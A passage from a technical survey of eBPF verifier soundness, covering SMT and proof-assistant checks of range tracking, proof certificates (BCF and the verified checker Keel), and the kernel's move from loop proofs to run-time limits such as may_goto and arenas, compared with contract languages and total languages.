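
whenever x is in a and y is in b, f(x, y) is in g(a, b).

If one register lies between 2 and 6 and another between 10 and 12, a routine that put their sum between 12 and 17 would be unsound, because the sum could be 6 + 12 = 18.

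A comparison leaves both numbers unchanged, so its condition is different. On the path where the comparison succeeds, the new descriptions must still include every pair of numbers that satisfies it, and on the other path they must still include every pair that doesn't.

Nobody can test these conditions on every input, because an addition takes two 64-bit tnums and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁰ such tnums.

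### Agni

Vishwanathan and colleagues built a tool called Agni that checks the conditions with an SMT solver. It works from the kernel's own C code, so nobody has to describe the verifier by hand each time its code changes:

1. A compiler translates the C code into a simpler intermediate language.
2. Agni fixes the instruction to be tested, such as a 32-bit OR. The compiler's optimiser then deletes the code for all other instructions.
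3. Agni turns what remains into equations between fixed-length words, with a new name for each new value, as in the escrow formula.
4. It adds the statements that x is in a, that y is in b, and that f(x, y) is not in g(a, b).

A solution to this formula is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the routine is sound for every input. The translation works because these parts of the verifier contain no loops or recursion.

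Agni has to test the tnum and the four ranges together, because the kernel's routines mix them. For example, the AND routine takes the lower limit of its unsigned range from the tnum it has just calculated.

In the first tests, all 16 versions from Linux 4.14 to 5.19 failed, but some of the counterexamples started from combinations of ranges and tnums that might never occur in practice. Every routine ends with a shared step that uses the ranges and tnums to tighten one another, and the next routine receives only that step's output. When Vishwanathan and colleagues limited the inputs to what this step can produce, versions 5.13 to 5.19 passed.

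The earlier versions still failed, with between 21 and 99 violations in each version listed, counting each pair of an instruction and a record that broke the condition as one violation. Of these, 27 were previously unknown, although kernel developers had since fixed them in unrelated patches. A single mistake can affect all five records, so there may be fewer separate mistakes than violations. For about 97% of the violations, Agni also produced an eBPF program of at most three instructions for which the verifier's record was wrong.

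Agni checks only the tracking of values, not pruning, so it could not catch CVE-2023-2163, the missing "precise" mark that let an attacker's program through. Versions 5.13 to 5.19 all contained that bug. Agni also left out multiplication, which the solver could handle only for 8-bit numbers. Its result depends on the compiler, the solver and Agni's translation being correct.

### Keeping up with the kernel

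Checking all the routines took about two and a half hours for Linux 4.14 and 36 hours for 5.19. From version 6.4, the solver ran for weeks without finishing, probably because developers had made the shared step more complex. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues solved this in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* by splitting each proof in two. One part shows that the instruction's own routine leaves out no possible result, and the other shows that the shared step never removes a possible value. Together, the two parts imply that the whole operation is sound.

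The split works only if each routine is sound without help from the shared step. The six routines for 64-bit and 32-bit AND, OR and XOR were not. If neither input could be negative, they copied the unsigned limits of the result into its signed range. With 8-bit numbers, for example, unsigned limits of 100 and 200 would give a signed range from 100 to −56, because 200 read as a signed 8-bit number is −56. No number is in that range, so it excludes the true result.

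This could happen only if an input's signed range excluded negative numbers while its unsigned range included numbers above 127. The shared step removes such mismatches, so the fault was harmless as long as that step stayed the same. The researchers' patch copies the limits only if they are still in order when read as signed numbers, and otherwise records the full signed range. Kernel developers accepted the patch, and Agni then checked version 6.8 in under 30 minutes.

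The shorter time made it practical to repeat the check as the code changes. According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, the tool is now part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests that run on proposed changes. The check must be repeated because each proof applies to only one version of the code. For example, when developers replaced the signed and unsigned limits with arcs in 2026, proofs about the old limits did not apply to the arcs.

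### Multiplication for every word length

An SMT solver treats 8-bit and 64-bit multiplication as separate problems, and the 64-bit one was too large. Edamana and colleagues instead proved their tnum multiplication sound in Rocq, where one proof by induction covers every bit width.

Their algorithm follows long multiplication in binary. It goes through the bits of the first number, starting at the right, and keeps a running total:

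- If the bit is 1, it adds the second number to the total.
- If the bit is 0, it leaves the total alone.
- If the bit is unknown, it calculates both totals and takes their union, in which a bit is known only if both totals agree on it.

It then shifts the second number one place to the left and moves to the next bit.

The proof compares this with an ordinary multiplication of two actual numbers. If the tnums for both numbers and for the total include the actual values before a round, they still do after it, because the shifts and the addition are sound and the union includes both possible totals. The total starts at exactly 0, so the final tnum must include the true product.

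The researchers also proved that no method could give a tighter result for the union. Their multiplication is slower than its predecessor, taking about 5.2 seconds for ten million random pairs compared with 4.5 seconds.

Linux now uses the algorithm, but the proof covers only the algorithm as written in Rocq and a modified C version that passes tnums by address. The kernel's functions pass them by value, which the verification software does not support. The kernel's version could still contain a mistake that the proof would not reveal, although the function is only about a dozen lines long.

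### Sending a proof with the program

In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The recipient checks the proof and does not have to trust the supplier or the software that found the proof. This can save a lot of work, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. To find two factors of 8,051 you may have to try many numbers, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

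A proof supplied in this way is called a certificate. If it contains an error, the recipient rejects the program, so a dishonest supplier gains nothing by sending a faulty certificate. The checker and the rules of reasoning it allows remain part of the trusted base.

Researchers applied the idea to the original packet filter long before eBPF. Cai and colleagues report that a later project, ExoBPF, tried it for eBPF but ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

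Sun and Su made the proofs smaller in the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, which they described in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025). They kept the existing verifier and used certificates only where it gets stuck. In November 2025 Sun sent the kernel's developers a first set of patches, which work as follows:

1. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it goes back through the path to find the instructions that affected the register in question.
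2. It follows those instructions again and writes down exactly what they calculate, without reducing the results to ranges or tnums.
3. It writes a formula stating that the program takes this path and that the safety check fails.
4. A solver outside the kernel looks for values that satisfy the formula. If there are none, it returns a proof of that fact.
5. The kernel checks the proof and continues with the corrected information.

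Solvers of this kind can have more than 500,000 lines of code, while BCF's proof checker has about 5,000.

One of Sun's examples has a path that no run can take. The program copies the sign bit of a 32-bit number into all 32 positions, which gives 0 or −1, and then ANDs the result with −134, which gives 0 or −134. The tnum represents the copies as separate unknown bits, so it also allows −136. The program tests for −136, and the verifier follows the "equal" path until it reaches an instruction that reads an uninitialised register. The solver's proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

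### The proof for the 800-byte buffer

The stack-trace program needs a much shorter proof. It writes its second trace at offset u, the length of the first trace, and allows it 800 − u bytes. Under BCF, instead of rejecting the program because the two maximums add up to 1,600, the verifier sends the solver this formula:

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800.

The solver returns a proof of 33 steps, numbered from 0 to 32, in 852 bytes. Its main conclusions are:

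| Steps | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + (800 − u) = 800 | the two terms in u cancel |
| 3 to 22 | the second trace starts at byte u | conversions between 32 and 64 bits have no effect here |
| 23 and 24 | the write ends at byte 800 | substitute the result of steps 3 to 22 into the sum |
| 25 to 29 | "the write ends past byte 800" is false | 800 is not greater than 800 |
| 30 and 31 | the write ends past byte 800 | the formula states this |
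| 32 | contradiction | the last two conclusions cannot both hold |

Step 1 also holds for 32-bit words, since subtracting u and adding it again gives the original word even if a result wraps around. Most of the proof deals with the conversions, because the kernel extends u to 64 bits to calculate the address and then takes the lower 32 bits for the safety check.

### How many programs the certificates rescued

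With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Some of the 512 programs share source code. Sun compiled the same sources with different compilers and settings, which produced 1,588 rejected files, and then removed files that the verifier had analysed in the same way as another file. The acceptance rate may therefore be different for the rejected programs that developers encounter in daily work.

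Starovoitov had looked through many of the failures and found that lots were similar. He asked Sun which gaps the failures revealed beyond the three the paper describes. If there were only a few, improving the verifier directly might be simpler than adding a proof checker.

Sun replied with several more cases. In one, a program tests that the lower half of a register is at most 499. Much later, it uses the lowest nine bits of the same register as an index into an entry of 501 bytes. The index cannot exceed 499, but the verifier no longer relates it to the earlier test and allows for values up to 511. Sun considered such cases hard to fix with small changes.

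Sun also argued that a proof checker is easier to maintain than the verifier. A developer who adds a field to the verifier's state has to consider how every instruction changes it and how it affects pruning. BCF's checker has 50 rules that don't depend on one another, so a developer can add or understand one without studying the rest.

In Proof-Carrying BPF, a related system by Cai and Nagarakatte, the compiler supplies the proofs instead. It runs a copy of the verifier, finds the points where the verifier could not proceed, and stores the proof certificates in the program file, so machines that load the program need no solver. But the copy has to match the kernel's verifier, and Starovoitov had objected in 2019 that a copy could not keep up with the kernel's changes.

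### Thirteen errors in the proof checker

When Cai and colleagues tried to prove BCF's checker correct, they found 13 errors in it:

| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps accepted without any check | 1 |
| Unsound rules | 6 |
| Missing checks that make other rules unsound or crash them | 4 |
| Other memory errors | 2 |

Step 1 of the 800-byte proof was among the unchecked steps. BCF's checker accepted any equation under the rule used in that step, so it would also have accepted u + (800 − u) = 700. Such steps made up 7.2% of the proof steps for the programs in BCF's own evaluation. Tests with genuine solver proofs could not expose the problem, because those proofs contain only true equations.

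One of the unsound rules simplifies comparisons between products by replacing y × a < x × a with three conditions: y and x differ, a is not 0, and y < x exactly when a is positive. This is correct for ordinary integers but not for words that wrap round. For signed 8-bit words with y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, y × a wraps round to −128 and x × a is 0, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false, because a is positive but 64 is not less than 0.

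Cai and colleagues used the rule to forge a 13-step certificate. It derives a false equation and then a contradiction without using the verifier's formula, so it "refutes" any formula, including one that is always true. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted the forged certificates they tested. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

Sun was right that the rules are independent, so each can be proved sound separately. But independence does not limit the damage from a wrong rule, because a single false conclusion is enough to refute every formula.

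### Keel

Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement called Keel, which reads the same certificates. They first wrote it as an ordinary functional program in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the verifier's formula has no solution.

The proof follows the certificate step by step. For each of the 50 rules, the researchers proved that if all the checker's earlier conclusions are true for every set of values that satisfies the formula, the next conclusion is too. A certificate must end in the conclusion "false", which is true for no values, so no values can satisfy the formula.

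One of the 50 rules applies simplifications from a table of 164 entries, each with its own proof. The rule for products remains, but it now applies only when the words are long enough to hold the products. Adding 13 more entries took a median of 35 lines of Lean per entry and required no changes to the checker's C functions.

The kernel cannot run Lean programs, so Keel also has a C version of about 6,600 lines. The researchers wrote it in a small subset of C that they defined inside Lean. They proved that it accepts a certificate only if the functional program does, never makes an invalid memory access, and frees all the memory it allocates, even when the kernel refuses to allocate more. The proof connecting the two versions is more than 52,000 lines long. The AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs and the checker, and Lean checked every proof.

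Keel must also limit its own work, because an attacker could send a short certificate whose shared parts expand enormously, like the doubled "not" program in Simplicity. Before reading a certificate, Keel sets time and memory budgets proportional to the input's size. As with gas, it deducts from them before every loop or allocation whose size depends on the input, and it rejects the certificate if either budget is too small for the deduction. The researchers proved that the budgets cover every part of the checker, so its time and memory grow at most in proportion to the input.

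They compared the two checkers on BCF's collection and on altered certificates:

- Of the 1,588 program files, a kernel with either checker loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362.
- Of 1,891 separate certificates, both checkers accepted the same 1,522. Keel accepted another 16 valid ones that BCF's checker could not evaluate.
- Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on 64 million certificates made by altering existing ones.
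- Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall. Nearly all certificates took 12 or 13 microseconds with either checker. For the slowest 1.4%, the median fell from 110 microseconds to 55.

Keel is faster mainly because it stores each expression only once, in a table. It can then check whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions in the table, whereas BCF's checker has to compare them part by part. Keel uses slightly more memory, though, with 13 kilobytes for the median certificate against 10 for BCF's checker.

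The guarantee still depends on several things the researchers did not prove. They list the part of the verifier that writes the formula, their definitions of word arithmetic and of C, their description of the kernel functions Keel calls, the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The guarantee also depends on Lean's own proof checker.

The verifier's part is probably the largest risk. Sun's first patches changed about 1,400 lines of the verifier, mostly to retrace a path and record its calculations. If that code left out an instruction that changes the offset, the solver could supply a correct proof of the wrong statement, and Keel would rightly accept it. Keel also does not examine programs that the verifier accepts without a certificate, so it would not have caught the errors in pruning.

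### Certificates that describe loops

BCF helps when the verifier gets stuck on a particular check, but the verifier still explores the program path by path and may reach its instruction limit. A group at the Technical University of Munich is trying to remove that search. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificates supply loop invariants, statements that hold at the start of every iteration of a loop.

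Suppose a program reads bytes 0 to n − 1 of an 800-byte buffer, one per round, and has already tested that n is at most 800. If i is the position of the next byte, a suitable invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 800. The checker has to confirm three things:

- The invariant holds at the start, when i is 0.
- It makes the read safe. The program enters the loop body only if i is less than n, so i is at most 799.
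- It still holds after the round, when i has risen by 1 and is at most n.

The checker goes through the loop body once, however many iterations the loop runs. The invariant alone doesn't show that the loop ends, which was Cree's concern about PREVAIL. A certificate could also include a measure that decreases with every iteration, here n − i, like the ones programmers write in Lean.

Unlike PREVAIL, the Munich checker does not have to discover the invariant, and it never calls a solver. A program outside the kernel does both, and can use the compiler's information about the source code. When this program cannot find a proof, it can explain the problem in terms of the source code in more detail than the kernel could.

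Sun has outlined a similar extension of BCF, in which the certificate lists the states that can occur at the start of each block of instructions. The kernel would analyse each block once for every listed state and check that the resulting states are listed for the blocks that follow. It would then need no "precise" marks. This extension was still a plan in November 2025. The Munich prototype runs, but only on a subset of eBPF programs. Fink reports preliminary results in which it does particularly well on larger programs, where the present verifier has to search most.

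Certificates of this kind require the kernel and the outside program to use the same definition of "safe". Fink calls this shared safety policy a central design problem. It has to cover every instruction, helper and program type, as well as pointers and resources such as locks, and change whenever the kernel does. Most of these rules currently exist only as code in the verifier. BCF leaves them there and sends out only a question about arithmetic. This makes BCF easier to adopt, but the kernel has to keep all the verifier's code and maintain a proof checker too.

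For large programs with loops, the Munich design could save much more work and eventually replace the code that has caused the most trouble. Somebody would have to write the policy and keep it correct, since a certificate proves only what the policy requires. CVE-2021-4204 arose because a helper's declaration did not give the length of a memory block. If the policy had the same omission, a program could overrun the block and still have a valid certificate.

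## How the limits were loosened

Certificates let the kernel accept more programs under the same rules, but its developers have also been relaxing those rules since 2014. Yu (2026) argues in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* that a safe and fast program is rather useless if it can't do anything interesting. Yu notes that early eBPF programs could not even read a table entry at a calculated position.

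The rules about loops changed the most:

| Year | What programmers could write | Why the program stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | up to 4,096 instructions, no loops | no instruction runs twice |
| 2019 | ordinary loops | the verifier has followed every round, within one million instructions |
| 2021 | `bpf_loop` | kernel code counts the rounds, up to 8,388,608 |
| 2023 | open-coded iterators | a kernel function eventually runs out of items |
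| 2024 | `may_goto` | a hidden counter reaches zero after about 8 million rounds |
| 2025 | timed `may_goto` | a clock ends the loop after about a quarter of a second |

### From 4,096 instructions to one million

At first a program could contain at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would process at most 32,768 while checking it. The Cilium community's *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021) traces how the developers raised the verifier's limit in steps to about 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000, and then to one million in Linux 5.2.

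Users found the old limits baffling. Starovoitov wrote in the 2019 patch that programs of a few hundred instructions could exceed the processing limit. The verifier sometimes accepted a program after a user added a debugging statement, or rejected one after a user deleted code.

People also found ways around the limits. Some applications compiled a program with a constant set to 100, tried to load it, and kept lowering the constant until the kernel accepted it. Others split a program into parts and chained them with tail calls, which jump from one program to another without returning. The kernel allowed 32 tail calls in a row, so a chain of 33 programs, each at the 4,096-instruction limit, could run about 135,000 instructions. A few users attached long lists of programs to one network hook, where the kernel didn't limit the number of programs. The instruction limit therefore made code more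 awkward but did little to shorten its running time.

Starovoitov's patch removed the size limit for privileged users and raised the processing limit to one million, which he described in 2025 as "just a number that felt big". Unprivileged programs still have the old size limit. In a documentation patch of April 2019, he told programmers that "the limits are being removed" and that the only way to find out whether the verifier would accept a program was to try loading it. He also promised that future kernels would accept every program that earlier ones had accepted. This promise makes each relaxation hard to reverse, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

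When Linux 5.3 allowed ordinary loops a few months later, the verifier's million-instruction budget also began to limit the running time of programs made only of ordinary branches and loops. No run of such a program can take more steps than the verifier processed in checking it. Each step of the run corresponds to a step of the check, and no step of the check can occur twice in one run, because the verifier prunes a path only against states it has finished exploring.

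The limit of one million instructions was still too low for some everyday tasks. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* gives the example of a program that searches a network packet. The packet's length field has 16 bits, so the verifier has to allow for 65,535 iterations, and a loop body of 16 instructions is enough to exceed the limit. The suggested fix is to search only the first 100 bytes.

### Moving the loop into the kernel

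*Add bpf_loop helper* (Koong, 2021) removed the need to check every round by moving the loop into trusted code. The programmer writes the loop body as a separate function and passes it to the helper `bpf_loop` with the number of rounds. The kernel then calls the function that many times, stopping early if it returns 1. In Koong's tests, replacing ordinary loops with the helper cut the checking time and the number of instructions processed by about 99%.

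The `bpf_loop` helper returns an error if a program specifies more than 2²³ (8,388,608) iterations. A function cannot get around this limit by repeatedly passing itself to `bpf_loop`, because the verifier rejects such recursion for exceeding the permitted call depth.

With this change, the guarantee that a loop would stop came from a short, plainly finite `for` loop inside the kernel instead of from the verifier's analysis. But the limit applies to each call, and Koong allowed one `bpf_loop` inside another. Two nested loops of the maximum length run the inner function 2⁴⁶ times, or about 70 trillion. At a nanosecond per call, this takes more than 19 hours, during which the kernel may be unable to do the work it interrupted. Like the doubled "not" program in Simplicity, the program is certain to stop, but it could run for too long for that guarantee to be of practical use.

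In his 2024 slides *Modernize BPF for the next 10 years*, Starovoitov listed the fixed limits on running time among eBPF's problems because they were "not safe enough".

### When a repeated state means "safe"

The loop body in `bpf_loop` must be a separate function, which receives its data through a single pointer. Nakryiko (2023), in *BPF open-coded iterators*, presented a loop syntax that reads more like ordinary C. The loop `bpf_for(i, 2, 5)` runs its body with i equal to 2, 3 and 4.

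This loop uses three kernel functions. One sets up the iterator, one returns the address of the next number, or null when none are left, and one cleans up. The verifier considers two outcomes for each call to the "next" function. It first checks the case where the call returns null, following the program to its exit. It then checks the case where the call returns a number, following the loop body back to the same call.

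If the verifier's state there matches the state from an earlier round, checking more rounds would add nothing new, and any number of them would be as safe as one. But the verifier's records also don't rule out a loop that runs forever. In an ordinary loop, the verifier reports this as "infinite loop detected" and rejects the program. In an iterator loop, it stops checking and accepts the loop because, as Nakryiko explains, the kernel's developers must write every "next" function so that it eventually returns null.

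In both ordinary loops and iterator loops, a repeated state means that every further round is safe and that nothing in the verifier's records will end the loop. The verifier has no other reason to conclude that an ordinary loop ends, but an iterator guarantees this from outside the program. The repeated state is a loop invariant, like the ones in the Munich certificates, except that the verifier finds it without help.

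This design relies more on the trusted base. A "next" function that never returned null would hang the machine even though the verifier had accepted the program. The comparison of states also matters more, because it now determines whether a loop is safe in every iteration. CVE-2026-90217 was a mistake in this comparison, in which the verifier failed to compare the pointer types of two iterators.

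### A counter inside the loop

Iterators and `bpf_loop` both require the programmer to choose a special form of loop in advance. In 2024 Starovoitov added an instruction, `may_goto`, that works in any loop. It normally does nothing, but the kernel can make it jump out of the loop. C programmers use it through a macro called `cond_break`:

`for (i = zero; i < cnt; cond_break, i++)`

When the verifier finds a `may_goto` instruction, it reserves eight bytes of the stack for a counter that the program cannot access. It then replaces `may_goto` with four instructions that load the counter, leave the loop if the counter is zero, subtract one, and store the result. The verifier now accepts even `for (;;) { cond_break; }`, a loop with no exit condition of its own.

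The variable `zero` in the first example helps get the loop accepted by hiding the starting value of `i` from the verifier. If the programmer writes `i = 0`, the verifier tracks the exact value of `i` in every iteration, so no state repeats and it has to check the iterations one at a time. Starovoitov's workaround is to keep the 0 in a global variable, whose value the verifier does not assume. The verifier then records `i` as unknown, the states match, and the check ends quickly.

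The fixed count was soon too small for some uses. An empty loop finishes its 8 million rounds in 3 milliseconds, and a program waiting for another processor to release a lock may need longer. *Timed may_goto* (Dwivedi, 2025) replaced the count with a time limit of about 250 milliseconds, enough for about 590 million rounds of an empty loop. Reading the clock every round would be slow, so the program reads it only once in 65,535 rounds. The average time per round rose from 0.36 to 0.42 nanoseconds, compared with 1.19 for `bpf_for`.

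Linux adopted the timed version, at first only for x86 processors. In June and July 2026, Guo and Jiang submitted patches to extend it to LoongArch and RISC-V processors (Guo, 2026, *LoongArch*; Jiang, 2026, *bpf, riscv*).

Dwivedi warns that a loop with a long body can exceed the quarter-second limit. If each iteration takes ten microseconds, two thirds of a second pass between clock readings. The kernel also keeps a separate count for each active function, so a program can use up the allowance more than once. Dwivedi expected a later feature, the ability to cancel a running program, to limit the total time.

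When time runs out, the program leaves the loop and continues with the code after it. Ethereum reverses all of a contract's changes when the gas runs out, but the kernel reverses nothing. If `may_goto` cuts a search short, the program may report that an item is missing without having checked the whole list, unless the programmer tests for this. McBride's petrol-driven programs avoid the problem because their types require the caller to handle the case where the petrol runs out.

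### Arenas

The same change happened with memory. eBPF programs could use only the data structures that kernel developers had built for them, such as hash tables, trees and linked lists. In his slides, Starovoitov calls adding new ones a never-ending race. Programmers who wanted another structure had to imitate it by storing items in an array and using array positions instead of pointers (Nakryiko, 2024).

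In 2024 Starovoitov introduced the arena, a region of up to four gigabytes that an eBPF program shares with an ordinary process. Inside it, the program can build any data structure with normal pointers, and the verifier does not have to prove that those pointers stay within bounds. The kernel's compiler discards the upper half of every arena address and adds the lower 32 bits to the region's starting address. Those 32 bits cover exactly four gigabytes, so even a corrupted pointer leads to somewhere in the region. An instruction can also add a small fixed offset, so the kernel leaves 32 kilobytes of unused space at each end to catch accesses that overshoot. Reads from parts of the arena with no memory behind them return zero, and the kernel ignores writes there.

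SafeBPF, the barrier described earlier, adjusts addresses in much the same way, but for all of a program's memory. The arena confines only pointers into the arena, and the verifier still checks all other pointers.

Arenas and `may_goto` work well together, for example when a program follows the pointers through a linked list stored in an arena. The verifier treats anything loaded from an arena as an unknown number, so the second iteration looks the same as the first and the verifier stops checking the loop. It can't rule out that a bug has made the list circular, but if that happens, `may_goto` ends the loop.

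Alden (2024), in *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years*, reports Starovoitov's view that these two features turn much of the verifier's work into run-time checks, and that eBPF is already Turing complete. That is true only in a loose sense, because a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, whereas an eBPF loop is limited to a quarter of a second and an arena to four gigabytes. As in a total language with fuel, a program can describe any computation, but the system limits how much of it runs.

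### Scalar evolution

Some relaxations do not move a check to run time. At a conference in December 2025, Zingerman said in *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (2025) that the verifier still had trouble with loops, partly because its widening, the enlarging of a range to cover later rounds, was too crude. If the new range is much too large, the verifier can no longer prove that the loop body is safe.

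Scalar evolution, the technique in Zingerman's 2026 prototype, calculates how far to widen. Take this loop:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 1000) {
    ...
    i++;
}
```

1. The verifier finds the jump back to the top and the test that every path to this jump must pass, here i < 1000.
2. It goes through the loop body once with a symbol in place of a number. If i starts a round as i₀, it ends the round as i₀ + 1 on every path. After k rounds its value is therefore i₀ + k. This formula is called a recurrence. If one path added 1 and another added 2, the verifier would have no formula for i.
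3. It puts the formula into the test. With i₀ = 0, the test fails once k reaches 1,000, so the loop has at most 1,000 rounds.
4. It widens i at the top of the loop to the range from 0 to 1,000. The test lets 0 to 999 into the body.
5. After the body, i is between 1 and 1,000. This lies within the range already recorded at the top, so the second visit ends the check. The verifier also knows that i is exactly 1,000 after the loop.

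The same method works for pointers. If a pointer p starts at p₀, the beginning of a buffer, and rises by 8 in each of 128 rounds, its value after k rounds is p₀ + 8k. When the last round begins, k is 127, so an eight-byte read covers bytes 1,016 to 1,023, and a 1,024-byte buffer is large enough.

The third step proves, before the program runs, that the loop stops. Scalar evolution thus allows longer loops while keeping the original kind of guarantee, which `may_goto` does not keep.

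Zingerman took the 6,705 programs for the May 2026 trial from the kernel's own tests, Meta, Cilium and a collection of replacement schedulers. Of the 382 complex programs, 89 needed over 50% less checking, 54 needed between 10% and 50% less, and 163 changed by less than 10%. In the best cases, the number of instructions checked fell from 230,000–340,000 to 10,000–41,000.

Of the 38 programs that only the prototype rejected, five used up the million-instruction budget. The other 33 failed early in the check, 12 of them in an arena-memory allocation function that several schedulers share. One scheduler's start-up program still passed, but four versions of it needed roughly six to twelve times as much checking. Under the 2019 promise, Linux could not adopt the prototype until the developers fixed these cases.

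Most of the difficulty came from loops where some register has no formula. Zingerman suggested two simpler designs. The verifier could use scalar evolution only when every changing register has a formula, which would help fewer loops. Or it could treat registers without a formula as completely unknown, which would make every loop quick to check but might reject more safe programs.

### Fewer rejections and more run-time checks

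By then the million-instruction limit was itself causing problems, because any change to the verifier or the compiler can push a large program over it. A company that upgrades its kernel may find that a program it has used for years no longer loads. Starovoitov called this a "horrible user experience", according to Alden's 2024 article. In his slides, he warns that a program is already in danger when the verifier has to process 100,000 instructions to check it, and suggests letting the verifier go beyond one million as long as it is making progress.

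At the same annual meeting in 2026, Starovoitov went much further and said he wanted almost no verifier errors to remain, according to *BPF in the agentic era*, an LWN article (Alden, 2026). Part of the reason was that coding agents work best when they can try something, read the error and quickly try again, but the verifier's messages are huge dumps that make the source of the problem hard to find. Starovoitov said that eBPF was the only kind of programming where he had seen language models give up instead of producing something.

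This was one person's experience, but it fits the earlier test of bpfix, where clearer reports helped a language model repair many more programs, though about half were still broken.

The verifier now both finds programmers' mistakes and protects the kernel from untrusted code, and Starovoitov's plan would separate these jobs. The Rust compiler can find many of the mistakes outside the kernel, where feedback is quick. A program that passes the Rust compiler without using `unsafe` code should also pass the verifier, and the kernel would add run-time checks wherever the verifier could not prove safety. Starovoitov presented these as ideas, not decisions, but confirmed that work on the run-time checks was under way. The verifier would stay in the kernel because the kernel cannot rely on a check made elsewhere.

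Zingerman's slides mention a related plan to use range analysis to remove unnecessary run-time checks. Today, if the verifier cannot prove that an offset stays within a buffer, it rejects the program. Under the new plan, the program would load but run slightly slower, because the run-time check would remain. The verifier could then accept the stack-trace program with its 800-byte buffer without a certificate. Wrongly concluding that an offset is safe would be as dangerous as before, because the verifier would remove the only check that could have stopped the program.

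### Loops in contract languages

Designers of contract languages have made similar trade-offs. In 2021, Algorand's version 4 replaced an advance calculation of how much computation a contract would use with a meter that counts it during execution. The advance calculation had given a valid limit only because jumps could only go forward. Both systems gave each contract call a budget of 700 units, so the network's worst case stayed the same. Programmers could now write loops, but they no longer had the assurance that a contract which passed the check would stay within the budget.

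Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017 and inherited its script language, replaced the old cap of 201 operations with a computation budget in May 2025. Its developers then scheduled two looping operations for May 2026. One marks the start of a loop, and the other jumps back to it until a condition holds. Each repetition uses part of the script's computation budget, so an endless loop makes the payment fail. Without these operations, script writers had to repeat the loop's code for every round, which made transactions larger.

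On Bitcoin itself, the developer Rusty Russell has proposed restoring the operations that Nakamoto disabled in 2010, without adding loops. Each script would get a budget based on the size of the transaction, and each operation would use some of it depending on how many bytes it handles. The budget would limit how large a script could make an item by repeatedly doubling it. If a join uses one unit for every byte it produces, a script that has 10 million units and starts with a one-byte item runs out at the 23rd doubling, which would have made the item about eight megabytes. Nakamoto's bans prevented this attack by removing joins from every script, including those that only joined two short strings.

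### Skipping the termination check

Total languages also have ways to skip a check, but most of them put nothing in its place. In Agda, a programmer can write the annotation `TERMINATING` above a function, and the function is then treated as terminating without being checked. Idris, which does not require every function to be total, offers `assert_total` for an expression and `assert_smaller` for a single argument. A programmer writing quicksort can use `assert_smaller` to state that the two newly built lists are shorter than the original, which is true but which the checker cannot prove by itself.

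If an annotation falsely states that a function terminates, Agda doesn't catch the error. The function `boom`, which calls itself forever and "proves" False, passes the checker with the annotation above it. Agda therefore has a safe mode that rejects any file containing such annotations, and readers who accept proofs from strangers can require it.

Lean's `partial` annotation does less damage. The compiler runs a partial function as written, but the logic treats it as an unknown function, so nobody can prove anything about it beyond its type. Lean also requires evidence that the result type has at least one value. `False` has none, so Lean rejects `boom` even when the programmer marks it as partial.

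### Erosion or replacement

Critics see the history of eBPF as a slow retreat from its original purpose. Commenting on `may_goto`, Cyberax (2024), in *Better linked-list traversal in BPF*, said the developers had rediscovered something WebAssembly did years ago. WebAssembly is an instruction set that web browsers run inside a confined block of memory, and its systems can meter loops at run time. Under Alden's 2024 article, the same reader argued that eBPF had abandoned all its original reasons for existing and that the kernel should switch to WebAssembly. Starovoitov defends the changes on the grounds that not everything can be settled in advance and that the kernel needs another line of defence in case the verifier is wrong.

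The run-time limits are at least as effective at making programs stop as the proofs they replaced. A proof that two nested loops will end after 70 trillion rounds offers no practical protection, while a clock limits the running time directly, if somewhat loosely. The check takes a fraction of a nanosecond per round and works even if the verifier has analyzed the loop incorrectly.

Confining pointers to an arena also protects the kernel, and is a good substitute there for a proof about ranges. An error of 1 in the verifier's records can let an attacker write outside a map, but no arithmetic can take an arena pointer out of its region. The program's own data is less protected than before, because a faulty index can overwrite a neighbouring item in the arena, and the process that shares the region may then read the corrupted value.

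Replacing proofs with run-time checks is harder for locks and other borrowed resources. *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?* (daroc, 2025), a comment by an LWN editor, lists what the verifier establishes beyond memory safety, including that a program never deadlocks, releases every lock it takes, and handles the kernel's reference counts correctly. A time limit cannot guarantee these properties, because a kernel that stopped a program at an arbitrary moment would have to find out which locks the program held and release them safely. The run-time limit in `may_goto` is safe because it only jumps to the end of a loop, and the verifier has already proved that the program releases everything on the path from there. Starovoitov's plan to let programs hold several locks at once would need ways to detect deadlocks as they happen and undo them.

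The critics are right about anything a user needs to know before the program runs. An author on Algorand could once be sure that an accepted contract would not run out of budget. If the verifier had followed a security tool's loop to the end, the tool would examine every byte it was written to examine, but a tool that relies on `may_goto` might stop early and let a packet through. No budget can restore this assurance, because a budget allows a program to stop before it finishes, which is the failure the user wanted to rule out. Proofs are the extreme case, since a mathematician relies on a proof after checking its type and usually never runs it, so a limit on its running time would have no effect.

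## Small plan languages for AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools, programs that let it read files, send messages or make payments. A budget gives little protection against an agent that sends money to the wrong account, because the payment may be one of its first actions. The agent's owner would like to check all its actions before they happen, but most agents never write out a complete list of them.

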